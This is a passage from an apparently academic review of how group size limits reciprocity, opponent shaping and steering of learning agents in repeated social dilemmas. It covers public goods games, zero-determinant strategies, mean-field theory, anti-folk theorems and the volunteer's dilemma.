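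Reciprocity weakens faster in the public goods game because each act of cooperation is also worth less as the group grows. A player loses 1 − r/n by contributing and gains r/n from each extra contribution by a co-player. In a larger group, each co-player therefore influences a smaller share of a lone reciprocator's response, and each contribution the reciprocator makes is worth less to that co-player. With r = 1.5, a lone reciprocator returns 0.72 to a contributor who loses 0.25 in a pair, but only 0.016 to one who loses 0.85 in a group of ten.

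Even universal reciprocity eventually fails. If everyone else plays proportional tit-for-tat, contributing returns 0.98 against a cost of 0.85 in a group of ten, so it pays. In a group of twenty, it returns 0.80 against a cost of 0.93. The largest group in which it still pays has 14 members. In general, cooperation requires

γ ≥ (n − r)(n − 1) / ((n − 1)² + r − 1).

*Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (Govaert and Cao, 2019) derives the same threshold for a related family of "generous" strategies. For r = 1.5, the two kinds of reciprocity compare as follows.

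| Players | Lowest γ, permanent punishment | Lowest γ, proportional tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.583 | 0.848 |
| 10 | 0.630 | 0.939 |
| 20 | 0.649 | 0.972 |
| 100 | 0.663 | 0.995 |

The discount factor can also stand for the probability of another round. The players must then expect to meet for about 16 rounds in a group of ten, 36 in a group of twenty and 196 in a group of a hundred. The expected number of rounds they need grows roughly in proportion to the size of the group.

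Nearly everyone must take part, however patient the players are. Even for players who value the future as much as the present, contributing is worthwhile only if at least n − r of their co-players reciprocate, so at most r − 1 can fail to. With r = 2, a player can tolerate one co-player who never reciprocates, whether the group has five members or five hundred. With r = 1.5, a single such co-player removes everyone else's reason to contribute.

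### Whether reciprocators can spread

So far the number of reciprocators has been fixed. Evolutionary biologists have asked how reciprocity could become common, using models in which successful strategies spread through a population. The classic paper is Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1988 work on the evolution of reciprocity in sizeable groups. Hilbe and colleagues describe its model as setting defectors against threshold versions of tit-for-tat, whose players cooperate only if at least k of the others cooperated in the previous round. Henrich and Boyd (2001) give the prediction that natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten, unless the members are very closely related.

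No threshold k works well both when reciprocators are rare and when they are common. Suppose a player cooperates only if all n − 1 others did. Among such reciprocators, one defection stops all cooperation, which gives everyone a strong reason not to defect. But the strategy can hardly get started when reciprocators are rare. If a tenth of the population are reciprocators and groups form at random, a reciprocator in a pair has another reciprocator as its partner one time in ten. In a group of ten, all nine of its co-players are reciprocators one time in a billion. A low threshold makes it easier to start, since a few reciprocators are enough, but when a group has more cooperators than the threshold requires, a member can defect without consequence.

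Relatedness helps because relatives tend to share a strategy, so reciprocators meet each other more often than they would by chance. According to *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups* (2016), modest relatedness is enough for a strategy to invade if it requires only a small fraction of the group to cooperate, but a strategy that requires almost everyone to cooperate needs high relatedness. The closest equivalent among learning agents is parameter sharing, in which several agents train one common policy, so when one becomes a reciprocator, the others do too.

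Hilbe and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who met in random groups to play a repeated public goods game with r = 2 and tended to imitate those who earned more. Players chose among five strategies: always defect, always cooperate, proportional tit-for-tat, an extortionate strategy and a generous one. In groups of fewer than six, the generous strategy was the most common. In larger groups, defection and extortion prevailed.

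Five strategies are a narrow choice, so the researchers repeated the simulation with r = 2.4 and allowed any strategy based on the previous round. Average payoffs were close to the maximum of 1.4 in small groups and lower in larger ones. Win-stay lose-shift was more common than chance would predict at every size tested, but it became less common as groups grew. The population spent more than 20 per cent of its time near that strategy in groups of fewer than five, and 12 per cent in groups of seven. The computation grows exponentially with the number of players, which limits such simulations to small groups.

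These results depend on keeping r fixed. Hilbe and colleagues cite earlier work in which win-stay lose-shift stays successful because r grows in proportion to n, so each contributor always recovers the same share of its contribution. They doubt this is realistic for problems such as managing a common resource. Boyd and Richerson's limit of about ten is best taken as a rough guide for groups whose members can respond only to the group as a whole. The public goods calculation above uses a different method and gives a similar limit of 14.

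### What one player can enforce alone

William Press and Freeman Dyson's extortion strategy, which M-FOS rediscovered, belongs to a wider class called zero-determinant strategies. A player using one can impose a fixed linear relation between its own payoff and its co-player's, whatever the co-player does. Hilbe, Wu, Traulsen and Nowak extended these strategies to social dilemmas of any size in 2014, and Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, reached a similar result by another method. In a group, the relation is

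co-players' average payoff = s × (own payoff) + (1 − s) × l.

The slope s sets how closely the payoffs move together, and l is what each player would earn if all used the same strategy. In the public goods game, an extortionate strategy has l = 0, the payoff of general defection, and a slope between 0 and 1, so its player never earns less than the others' average. A generous strategy has l = r − 1, the payoff of full cooperation, so its player never earns more than the others' average. An equaliser has a slope of 0 and holds the others' average at l.

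Proportional tit-for-tat, with a slope of 1, is the easiest case to follow. In a very long game, a player using it cooperates as often as its co-players do on average. Everyone receives the same share of the public good, so payoffs differ only by what each player contributes, and the player earns the same as the others' average. The other strategies rely on a similar identity. Over a long game, increases and decreases in a player's rate of cooperation cancel out, so if the player ties those changes to a chosen combination of payoffs, that combination must also average to zero.

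A player can enforce such a relation without changing what the others do. A proportional tit-for-tat player surrounded by nine defectors ends up defecting too. Everyone then earns zero, which still satisfies the relation.

Some forms of control disappear as the group grows. Pan and colleagues found that an equaliser can impose a narrower range of payoffs in larger groups, and that beyond a certain size equalisers no longer exist. With r = 1.5, Govaert and Cao's conditions imply that one player in a group of two or three can fix the others' average payoff anywhere from 0 (everyone defects) to 0.5 (everyone cooperates). In a group of five, the player can fix it only from 0.2 to 0.3, and in a group of six or more, not at all.

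Extortion holds up better as the group grows. In the same game, an extortioner can hold the others' average payoff to 26 per cent of its own in a group of ten, and to about 33 per cent in a very large group. A milder extortioner that leaves the others 80 per cent needs no more patience in a group of a hundred than in a group of ten; it needs a γ of about 0.88 in both. How little an extortioner can leave the others depends on the game. In a snowdrift game where clearing the road is worth 2 to each player and costs 1 in total, an extortioner must leave its co-player at least half its own payoff in a pair, and must leave the others an average of at least 94 per cent in a group of ten.

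This lasting power over relative payoffs is less useful for shaping than it looks. Govaert and Cao point out that when the slope is positive, the co-players' collective best response is also the best outcome for the player using the strategy. A self-interested learner will tend to find that response when it is the only co-player, but in a group no single co-player controls the collective response, and each can defect and leave the others to satisfy the extortioner. M-FOS could extort a single naive learner because that learner gained from its own cooperation, but in a larger group most of that gain goes to other players.

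A generous strategy is stable against a defector only if its slope is above (n − 2)/(n − 1), which is 0.5 in a group of three, 0.89 in a group of ten and 0.99 in a group of a hundred. As the group grows, a stable generous strategy therefore has to become less generous and approach proportional tit-for-tat.

Hilbe and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles one shaper among naive learners. One player kept a fixed strategy throughout, while the others took turns trying alternatives and usually kept those that earned more. In small groups, the co-players tended to become cooperative if the fixed player used proportional tit-for-tat, extortion or generosity, and selfish if it always defected or always cooperated. In groups of eight, the mix of strategies among the co-players was almost the same whatever the fixed player did, except that an unconditional cooperator still encouraged defection.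 The fixed player's payoff fell as the group grew, whichever strategy it played.

The n − r rule helps to explain the result. With r = 2, a very patient player in a group of eight needs six reciprocators among its seven co-players before it does better by contributing, and the fixed player is only one of them. In a group of three, it needs only one. The experiment does not show what a more capable shaper could do, because the fixed player could not change its approach as the others learned, and all the players were limited to the same five strategies. A larger alliance of zero-determinant players can also enforce more than a single player can.

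### Targeted responses and pairwise links

One reply is that larger groups weaken only the kind of reciprocity that affects everyone at once. Suppose a player in a group of ten withdraws its contribution to punish one defector, with r = 1.5. The defector loses 0.15, far less than the 0.85 it gained by defecting, while the eight bystanders lose 0.15 each, or 1.2 in total. In a group of a hundred, the defector loses only 0.015, but the bystanders' total loss rises to 1.47. Other reciprocators may then treat the punisher as a new defector and withdraw too.

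A player can avoid part of this dilution by choosing whom to respond to. In Souly and colleagues' game, a shaper could copy one co-player's last move and ignore everyone else. That co-player then gets back 1.92 points for each point it gives up, as it would in a pair, however large the group is. This shaper gives the others no incentive, so it can teach only one co-player at a time. It must also be able to see what each player did, not just how many cooperated. This approach fails in the public goods game because most of the value of the copied contribution goes to everybody else. The contribution is worth only r/n to the chosen co-player, or 0.14 after discounting in a group of ten.

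A reward or punishment that only the chosen player receives can restore reciprocity in a large group. Suppose that two members also exchange favours in every round, that each favour takes 1 unit from the giver and is worth 3 to the receiver, and that each member will end the exchange for good if the other stops contributing to the public good. A member who stops both contributing and returning favours saves less than 26 units in total, after discounting, but loses 48 units' worth of exchange. The loss exceeds the saving in a group of ten or ten thousand, because the value of the favours does not depend on n. A hundred players arranged in 50 such pairs would all have reason to contribute, even though each is linked to only one other player.

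Expulsion is another targeted response. If the remaining members would rather keep the group large, expelling a defector hurts them too, so the defector may not believe the threat. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) shows that ostracism can still promote cooperation, even in a game with a known last round, where the only equilibrium of the ordinary N-player prisoner's dilemma is defection throughout.

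Hilbe and colleagues list pairwise incentives, alliances and central institutions among the ways large groups could sustain cooperation when repetition alone fails. They add that each is costly and needs its own explanation. In the example of the paired players, a member who ends the exchange gives up 2 units a round to punish its partner, while the whole group benefits from the partner's contributions.

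## Influence in very large populations

A direct link between two players does not weaken as the group around them grows. But when agents respond only to the population as a whole, each agent's influence usually shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Two bodies of theory describe this effect. Mean-field game theory assumes a population so large that no individual affects it. Work on repeated games starts with a finite group and examines how large it must be before one player's behaviour stops affecting the others.

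### The mean-field limit

In the mean-field limit, each agent responds only to the distribution of the others' behaviour. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games beyond Perfect Homogeneity* (2025) reviews the standard model, in which every player is infinitesimal and takes that distribution as given.

In the smooth public good, the shaping term fell roughly as 1/n relative to the direct benefit. The same happens in any game where an agent's return depends smoothly on its own parameter and on the average of its co-players' parameters. One agent makes up 1/(n − 1) of the average that each co-player faces, so its effect on each co-player's next learning step shrinks at that rate. Each co-player likewise makes up only 1/(n − 1) of the average that the agent faces. The shaping term multiplies these two effects and sums over n − 1 co-players, so it is proportional to 1/(n − 1), while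 the naive gradient does not shrink. If the shaping term is half as large as the naive gradient in a pair, it is about 6 per cent as large in a group of ten and 0.05 per cent in a group of a thousand. In the limit of large n, a lone shaper using Foerster and colleagues' rule makes the same update as a naive learner.

The anticipation term, which Foerster and colleagues left out, remains in very large populations. The co-players' next steps together move the average by about the same amount whatever the group's size, so an agent can still gain by predicting where the population is heading, even though it cannot change that direction.

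A more patient shaper faces much the same problem. Suppose every player does best by contributing a fixed amount plus half of its co-players' average contribution. If one player permanently gives one more unit and everyone else adjusts fully, each co-player gives 1/n of a unit more, which is 0.5 units in a pair, 0.1 in a group of ten and 0.001 in a group of a thousand. In a large group, the co-players' combined contribution still rises by almost one unit, but if the benefits depend on the average contribution, the player itself gets almost none of them. A shaper that maximised global welfare instead of its own reward would count the whole effect.

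Influence declines more slowly with population size when players react strongly to one another. If players match 99 per cent of the average instead of half, the extra unit eventually moves each co-player by 0.92 units in a group of ten and by 0.5 in a group of a hundred, although the adjustment is slow.

These calculations assume anonymity, meaning that payoffs and responses depend on how many players take each action, not which ones. They also assume that incentives change smoothly with average behavior and that no agent can single out a co-player for reward or punishment. A shaper that copies one chosen co-player's moves violates anonymity, and threshold games violate smoothness.

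### How many players can be decisive

In a threshold game, one more cooperator can change everyone's payoff, but only when the others are exactly one short of the threshold. A majority vote works the same way. If everyone else votes at random, one voter decides the result only when the others split evenly, which has a probability of 8 per cent among 101 voters and 0.8 per cent among 10,001. The voter's influence falls as 1/√n, more slowly than the 1/n of the smooth case.

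Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (1996) showed in *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* that no other rule gives players more influence on average. They call a player pivotal if its action can change the probability of an outcome by more than some chosen amount, and they found a limit on the number of pivotal players that does not depend on population size. In *The Player's Effect*, Gradwohl, Reingold and colleagues (2008) prove a simple version for players who choose between two actions by independent fair coin tosses. Their result implies that fewer than 100 players can each shift the probability of an outcome by more than ten percentage points, whether the population is a thousand or a million.

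A similar limit holds even if the players are only pairwise independent. Gradwohl and colleagues also extended the limit to coalitions of a fixed size, under a stronger form of independence. Once a limited number of players are removed, no coalition of that size among the rest has much effect.

The limit can fail without any independence among players. If all players always vote the same way, each vote predicts the result perfectly. Agents that share parameters come close to this case.

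The limit also depends on uncertainty about what the others will do. If a hunt needs three players and exactly two others are certain to turn up, the third is decisive in a group of any size.

### Why noisy observation matters

In a repeated game, even a small player can influence the others, because they can respond to what it does. The folk theorem, a family of results, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself. It holds for any fixed number of players, provided they learn enough about each other's moves.

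With exact observation, the size of the group need not matter. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the players learn after each round only whether anyone defected. While the others cooperate, each player's move determines what everyone learns, so the players can sustain cooperation with the same discount factor in a group of any size.

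Occasional mistakes undo this. Suppose each player defects by accident in 1 per cent of rounds. A deliberate defection then changes the announcement only if nobody else defects by accident in that round. The probability of this is 91 per cent in a group of ten, 37 per cent in a group of a hundred and 0.004 per cent in a group of a thousand.

Economists first studied the problem as one of price-fixing. Green (1982, first published in 1980) showed in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* that firms in a large market are not visible enough to sustain collusion unless they have extraordinarily precise information. Sabourian (1990), in *Anonymous repeated games with a large number of players and random outcomes*, studied games in which players see a random signal that depends only on the overall distribution of actions. Under some further conditions, patient players in any subgame-perfect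 equilibrium (one in which every threat is credible) behave almost as they would in a single round. In *Large Non-Anonymous Repeated Games*, Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky used their limit on pivotal players to extend this result to games where players can respond to signals about particular individuals, which shows that being identifiable is not enough to preserve influence.

These are results about what happens as n grows without limit. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, give a bound for groups of a definite size. They use differential privacy, a measure from computer science of how little a published statistic reveals about any one person. A signal is (ε, δ)-differentially private if one player's change of action can multiply the probability of any set of signals by at most e^ε and add at most δ to it. With payoffs scaled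 to lie between 0 and 1, no player in equilibrium can have more to gain in the current round, by switching action, than

η = γ/(1 − γ) · (ε + δ),

where γ is the discount factor. (Pai and colleagues use δ for the discount factor and γ for the second privacy parameter.)

In the proof, a player tempted to defect is deterred only by how the others will respond, and they can respond only to the signal. If the signal is almost equally likely whether or not the player defects, so is the response. The expected loss from defecting is then at most ε + δ on the payoff scale, and the future counts γ/(1 − γ) times as much as the current round, or 24 times when γ is 0.96.

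Suppose a group of n players plays the public goods game with r = 1.5, and the moves of ten randomly chosen members are published after each round. Members learn nothing else, even from their own payoffs. A defection affects the published record with probability 10/n, so ε is 0, δ is 10/n and η is 240/n. Contributing lowers a player's payoff by about 0.4 on the payoff scale. Full contribution is therefore impossible in groups of more than about 600, and in a group of 6,000 each player contributes at most about 10 per cent of the time.

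If the players instead see a count of how many players chose each action, with a fixed amount of random error, η falls roughly as √(log n)/n. Pai and colleagues also considered players who each receive a private, noisy estimate of what every action would have earned, the kind of feedback many learning algorithms use. Here η vanishes only under a stronger condition, that one player's effect on another's payoff falls faster than about 1/√n.

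The same bound rules out harmful arrangements that depend on repeated play, including price-fixing and extortion. But it applies only to equilibria, in which every player responds optimally to the others' strategies, and not to the period when naive learners are still adapting. The gradient calculation above covers that period, but only for smooth, anonymous games.

### How patience and information must grow

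The theorems so far hold patience fixed while the group grows. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky let group size, patience and information change together. They measure information by channel capacity, C, which is the most that the public signal can reveal about everyone's actions in one round. A yes-or-no announcement has a capacity of at most one bit, while a separate report on each player can have one proportional to the group size, n.

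They assume that each player's actions sometimes go wrong at random, independently of the others'. The average gain from defecting that any equilibrium can deter is then at most a constant times

√(γC / ((1 − γ)n)).

Cooperation is therefore impossible when n/C is much larger than 1/(1 − γ), the expected number of rounds. When the signal has a fixed size, as a market price does, cooperation requires the expected number of rounds to grow at least in proportion to n. The methods behind the earlier theorems would prove only that it must grow at least in proportion to √n.

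The paper's second theorem shows that this bound is nearly exact. If a random audit publicly reveals each player's actual move with a fixed probability, cooperation is possible as long as the expected number of rounds grows slightly faster than log n. The equilibrium that achieves this divides the game into long blocks of rounds. Each player earns rewards for the next block only through its own record, so another player's mistake doesn't count against it.

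Punishing the whole group works far less well. The best such scheme punishes everyone if the number of cooperators falls below a threshold. For one player's move to matter much, the count must often land close to the threshold, but then the group also often falls short by accident and loses the benefits of cooperation. If accidental failures are rare, each player's move has almost no effect on whether the group is punished, so the punishment has to be enormous.

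Suppose 10 per cent of moves go wrong and the temptation to defect is 0.4 of the payoff range. By Sugaya and Wolitzky's approximation, collective punishment then requires an expected horizon of at least 4 rounds in a group of a hundred, about 5,000 in a group of a thousand and more than 10³² in a group of ten thousand.

| What players learn and how they respond | Expected rounds needed as n grows |
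|---|---|
| Whether anyone defected, with no mistakes | The same at every size |
| A separate report on each player, with individual punishment | Slightly faster growth than log n is enough |
| One public statistic of fixed size | At least in proportion to n |
| Everyone's moves, with collective punishment | Almost exponential growth |

Sugaya and Wolitzky's real-world example of individual punishment is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-sanctioned cartel with more than 7,000 members. It monitors members' sales and can search the premises of those who break its rules, impound their syrup and fine them. It does not rely on the threat of a price war that would hurt everyone.

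### Contagion

Random matching can restore even an anonymous player's influence. In each round, the population splits into random pairs that play the prisoner's dilemma, and nobody recognises anyone. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that a contagion strategy can sustain cooperation in this setting. Each player cooperates until it sees a defection, and then defects against everyone it meets.

Each defector passes defection on to its next partner, so the number of defectors roughly doubles in every early round. A single defection reaches half of a population of one thousand in about ten rounds, and half of a population of one million in about twenty. The first defector soon meets other defectors, and that prospect can be enough to deter it from defecting. Its influence grows beyond 1/n because every response sets off further responses. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random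 Matching* (Ellison, 1994) showed that cooperation sustained by the threat of spreading defection does not require extreme patience and can survive small amounts of noise.

Cooperation does not survive players who always defect. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) studied populations that contain an unknown number of such players. If a rational player imitates one, the population behaves exactly as if it contained one more. When 101 permanent defectors are about as likely as 100, the imitation hardly changes the behaviour anyone expects to see. The imitator therefore loses little of the others' cooperation and keeps the gain from defecting. As the population grows, almost everyone defects in every equilibrium, however patient the players are and however well they observe each other.

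Permanent defectors can limit cooperation even when they are a tiny fraction of the population. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, suppose that each member of a very large population is independently a permanent defector, with 100 expected in total. The bound in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* then implies that the population can achieve at most 16 per cent of the gain from full cooperation. If only one is expected, the bound is too weak to rule anything out.

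Targeted rewards do not necessarily solve this problem. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) allowed players to recognise each other and to pay contributors. Large populations still could not provide a public good voluntarily if some members never contributed, but they could if non-contributors could be penalised. This is a serious obstacle for learning agents because a large population is likely to include some agents with fixed policies or faulty training.

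### Players whose weight does not shrink

Mean-field theory has a separate model for a player that stays influential however large the population grows. In this model, a major player, such as a dominant firm or a government, faces a very large population of minor players. *Finite State Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Players* (2016) was inspired by a model of computer owners under cyber attack, where the attacker is a natural major player. In *Learning Discrete-Time Major-Minor Mean Field Games* (2023), each minor player's policy depends on its own state, the major player's state and the distribution of the population.

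The earlier example shows why such a player keeps its influence. Suppose players still contribute a fixed amount plus half the average, but one player always counts for 10 per cent of that average. If that player gives one more unit, every minor player eventually gives 0.09 units more, whether there are a hundred of them or a million. A coalition with a fixed share of the population could have a similar effect if its members acted together.

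In a Nash equilibrium of these games, the major player takes the minor players' policies as given, which roughly corresponds to naive learning. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, it anticipates their response, roughly as in shaping, like the leader in Fiez and colleagues' work. But a major player can influence the minor players even without committing first. *Strategic advantages in mean field games with a major player* (2020) describes Nash equilibria in which the major player's actions directly restrict what the minor players can do, so it can force them to move in a particular direction.

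The theorems on negligible players allow for this kind of exception. Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998), in *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, studied one large player facing many small ones whose actions it observes with noise. If the number of actions available to the large player stays bounded, the equilibria approach those of a game with infinitely many small players. Only the small players become negligible. Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound on incentives also applies only to the average player. In one of their examples, a seller faces thousands of buyers and only the seller is tempted to cheat, so monitoring the seller is enough to sustain cooperation.

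### Steering learners with payments

An outside party can also keep its influence by changing the learners' rewards directly. Most of this research concerns no-regret learners, whose average reward over time comes close to what the best single action would have earned in hindsight. Many standard learning algorithms have this property, so the outside party can rely on it without knowing exactly how the agents learn.

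*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) considers a mediator that tries to move players to a particular Nash equilibrium. The mediator offers payments that make each player's part in that equilibrium its best action whatever the others do, with a small bonus to break ties. Each departure from that action then adds to the player's regret, so a no-regret learner cannot depart often. Once the players have settled, the mediator pays only the bonus, which it can make smaller when there are more rounds.

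In games with a single simultaneous move per round, the average payment and the average distance from the target are both at most 2√ε, where ε is the number of players times each player's average regret per round, so the guarantee weakens as the group grows. If a player's total regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, as is typical, ten times as many players can require a hundred times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

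The total payment cannot stay within a fixed budget, even though the average payment can fall to zero. If the budget is B, the players can satisfy the no-regret condition and still play a worse equilibrium in all but B² + 2B rounds.

The payments fade only because the target is already an equilibrium. In Souly and colleagues' five-player stag hunt, a hunting party of three is an equilibrium, so a mediator could establish it and then pay almost nothing. Full contribution to a public good is not an equilibrium without reciprocity, so with r = 1.5 and a thousand players, the mediator would have to pay each player almost one unit every round, indefinitely. Paying players individually keeps the mediator's influence from being diluted, but the total payment grows with the population.

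*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) extends the approach to mean-field populations whose rewards the mediator does not know in advance. The mediator has to learn about the agents while steering them. The total gap between the agents' behaviour and the target grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average gap tends to zero. The mediator's total payments beyond a baseline scheme that makes the target an equilibrium also grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The results are theoretical, with no experiments.

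Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, dropped the no-regret assumption and trained a steering strategy by reinforcement learning. The strategy infers how the agents learn from the history of play, and balances the quality of the outcome against the cost of the payments. This resembles meta-learned shaping, except that the steering party changes the agents' rewards instead of playing the game with them. Later work on incentive designers in small groups has the same structure.

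No published work appears to put learning awareness into a mean-field model. Existing models include major players that anticipate a population's response and mediators that pay learners, but not ordinary members of a population who try to shape the others' learning. Souly and colleagues suggested that shaping may perform poorly in the limit, but they extrapolated from groups of three to five.

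## Why each shaper would rather leave the work to others

An agent with plenty of influence over its co-players may still prefer not to use it. Shaping is a burden on the agent that does it, while the whole group may benefit if it makes a defector cooperate. Self-interested agents then have the same reason to avoid shaping as they do to avoid contributing to a public good. But shaping can also be used to exploit others, which gives agents a strong reason to do it.

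### What shaping costs and who benefits

A shaper usually gives up reward while it teaches, either by withholding cooperation or by taking a loss to reward or punish a co-player. It may also learn its policy more slowly. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a shaper updated its policy only once for every 1,000 updates by its naive co-players.

Shaping also takes extra computation. Lu and colleagues objected that earlier methods need higher-order derivatives, but *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) points out that their own method, M-FOS, has to go through many complete training runs in sequence. That paper tries to avoid both requirements by giving agents an extra reward for reciprocating, which ordinary learning algorithms can handle.

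*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a public goods game with punishment. A contributor gives up 1 unit of payoff and adds 3 to a pot that all members share equally. A punisher can give up 0.35 to take 2 from a defector. In a group of ten, a member gains 0.7 by defecting, so the threat of one such punishment is enough to make contributing the better choice.

Suppose the defector learns this and starts to contribute. The group then gains an extra 3 per round, and each member gets a tenth of it, or 0.3. The shaper alone gave up the 0.35, while the eight bystanders gain 2.4 between them without giving up any of it.

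### Whether shaping pays an agent acting alone

If nobody else will do it, the shaper has to compare 0.35 with its own share of the extra contributions, which is 3/n per round. With the discount factor at 0.96, as before, the conversion has to last this long to repay its cost:

| Group size | Shaper's return per round | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 16 |

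In groups of more than 214, the shaper never recovers what it loses by punishing, even if the conversion is permanent. These figures also assume that one punishment is enough to convert a learner, but naive learners change their policies in small steps. If a conversion takes ten punishments in a group of ten, it has to last 16 rounds for the shaper to recover its losses.

*Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (Oliver, 1980) gives the general condition that using an incentive is rational if the resulting change in others' behaviour is worth more to the user than the incentive costs. This can hold even when contributing is irrational. In the group of ten, an agent that contributes loses 0.7 every round, but an agent that pays 0.35 for a lasting conversion comes out ahead.

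A self-interested agent may therefore enforce contributions without contributing itself. In *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, Heckathorn (1989) found that cooperation in enforcing contributions can be surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in making them, and argued that such hypocrisy may help collective action get started.

### Waiting for someone else

Even when shaping would benefit a lone agent, that agent may hold back if another might do it instead. This depends on whether one shaper's effort can substitute for another's. Nobody gains by waiting if ten shapers can each convert a different defector, but if any one of them can do all the shaping needed, each would prefer that another did it.

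Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, described this situation. Each of n players can volunteer at a cost c, and if at least one does, everyone gets a benefit b, which is greater than c. Suppose all players abstain with the same probability q. A volunteer gets b − c for certain. An abstainer gets b unless all n − 1 others also abstain, so its expected payoff is b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b. The probability that nobody volunteers is then

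qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If shaping costs half of what it is worth to each player, the results are as follows.

| Potential shapers | Chance that each one shapes | Chance that nobody shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 49.7% |

Each potential shaper's expected payoff is b − c at every group size, the same as from always volunteering, because the losses when nobody volunteers cancel the gains from free-riding. Naive learners, who cannot shape, get b whenever someone volunteers, so they average 0.75b with two potential shapers and 0.54b with ten.

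Separate learners are unlikely to stay at this equilibrium. If one agent starts out slightly more willing to shape, the others gain less from shaping and learn to do less of it. This gives the willing agent more reason to continue, and eventually it does all the shaping. Agents with shared parameters cannot divide the roles this way unless they observe something that tells them apart, so they remain at the symmetric equilibrium, where the failure rate is high. A shaper that looks further ahead has a reason to hold out so that another agent learns to volunteer first.

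The effect of group size also depends on how the benefit and the cost are modelled. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) notes that many changes to the game preserve the two standard predictions of less volunteering and more frequent failure in larger groups. But if effort raises the chance of success gradually, a larger group may succeed more or less often. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the cost of volunteering falls as more players volunteer, and larger groups can succeed more often if the cost is low enough to begin with.

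### When one shaper is not enough

One reciprocator was not enough in the earlier calculation with proportional tit-for-tat, where a group of ten needed four before cooperation paid the rest. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, analysed the volunteer's dilemma with such a threshold. If success takes k volunteers, a player's effort matters only when exactly k − 1 of the others volunteer. If each player volunteers with probability p, the equilibrium condition is

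C(n − 1, k − 1) · pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = c/b,

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 of the n − 1 others. With k = 1, this is Diekmann's condition again.

With a threshold above one, failure can become certain, not just more frequent. The left-hand side has a maximum, and if c/b is above it, nobody volunteers in any equilibrium of this kind. When two out of four must act, the maximum is 0.44. At the relative cost of 0.5 used above, a group of four needing two volunteers therefore never succeeds, while a group of ten needing one still succeeds about half the time.

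When the relative cost of volunteering is 0.2, groups needing two volunteers succeed 91 per cent of the time with four members and 79 per cent with ten. Groups needing six can succeed only if they have at most 22 members. These results are for the best equilibria in which everyone behaves alike. There is always another in which nobody volunteers, because a lone volunteer would bear the cost and achieve nothing.

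Learning agents can run into the same start-up problem. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020), Köster, McKee and colleagues trained 24 separate learners in a world where berries ripen faster if more of them are the same colour. Agents could replant berries in a new colour, but this took time they could have spent eating. The agents did establish common colours, despite both start-up and free-rider problems.

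The number of shapers required may also grow with the group, as the number of reciprocators did under the n − r rule. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2024), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, studied games in which only a fixed number of players can shirk without ruining the result, and suggested that such games may describe the punishment of free-riders better than the volunteer's dilemma does. If costs are low enough, almost everyone in a large group doing their part can be a stable state. But the range of starting points that lead to this state shrinks to nothing as the group grows, so a large population of learners starting with random policies would almost never reach it.

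### Shaping for private gain

So far the shaper has benefited only through its share of the common good. A shaper that can exploit a naive learner keeps much more of the gain, so it has no reason to wait for another agent to do the shaping. In one of the games that Garcia Segura and colleagues gave their language-model agents, the shaper averaged 2.98 per round and held its co-player to 1.01. In another, the co-player averaged 0.1, less than it would have earned from mutual defection.

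Souly and colleagues' N-player prisoner's dilemma shows what happens when several agents shape their opponents at once. Each player gets two points for every co-player who cooperates, plus one extra point for defecting. As an extreme case, suppose there are five players, and the shapers always defect yet somehow keep all the naive learners cooperating.

| Shapers | Each shaper gets | Each naive learner gets | Average |
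|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1 | – | 1.0 |

Without a shaper, the naive learners all defect. A single shaper makes everyone better off, including the learners it exploits, because the learners now cooperate with each other. Each further shaper turns a cooperator into an exploiter and lowers every other player's payoff by two points. Shapers compete for a limited number of cooperative learners, so each does best when it is the only shaper.

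Real shapers could not go quite this far. An agent that never cooperates gives its co-players no reason to cooperate, so an extortioner has to return some cooperation. With four shapers, the remaining learner would earn less than it does when everyone defects, and a competent learner would eventually stop cooperating. Shapers may also shape each other into cooperating, as extortioners did in Weis and colleagues' two-player experiments. If all five agents cooperated, each would get 8.

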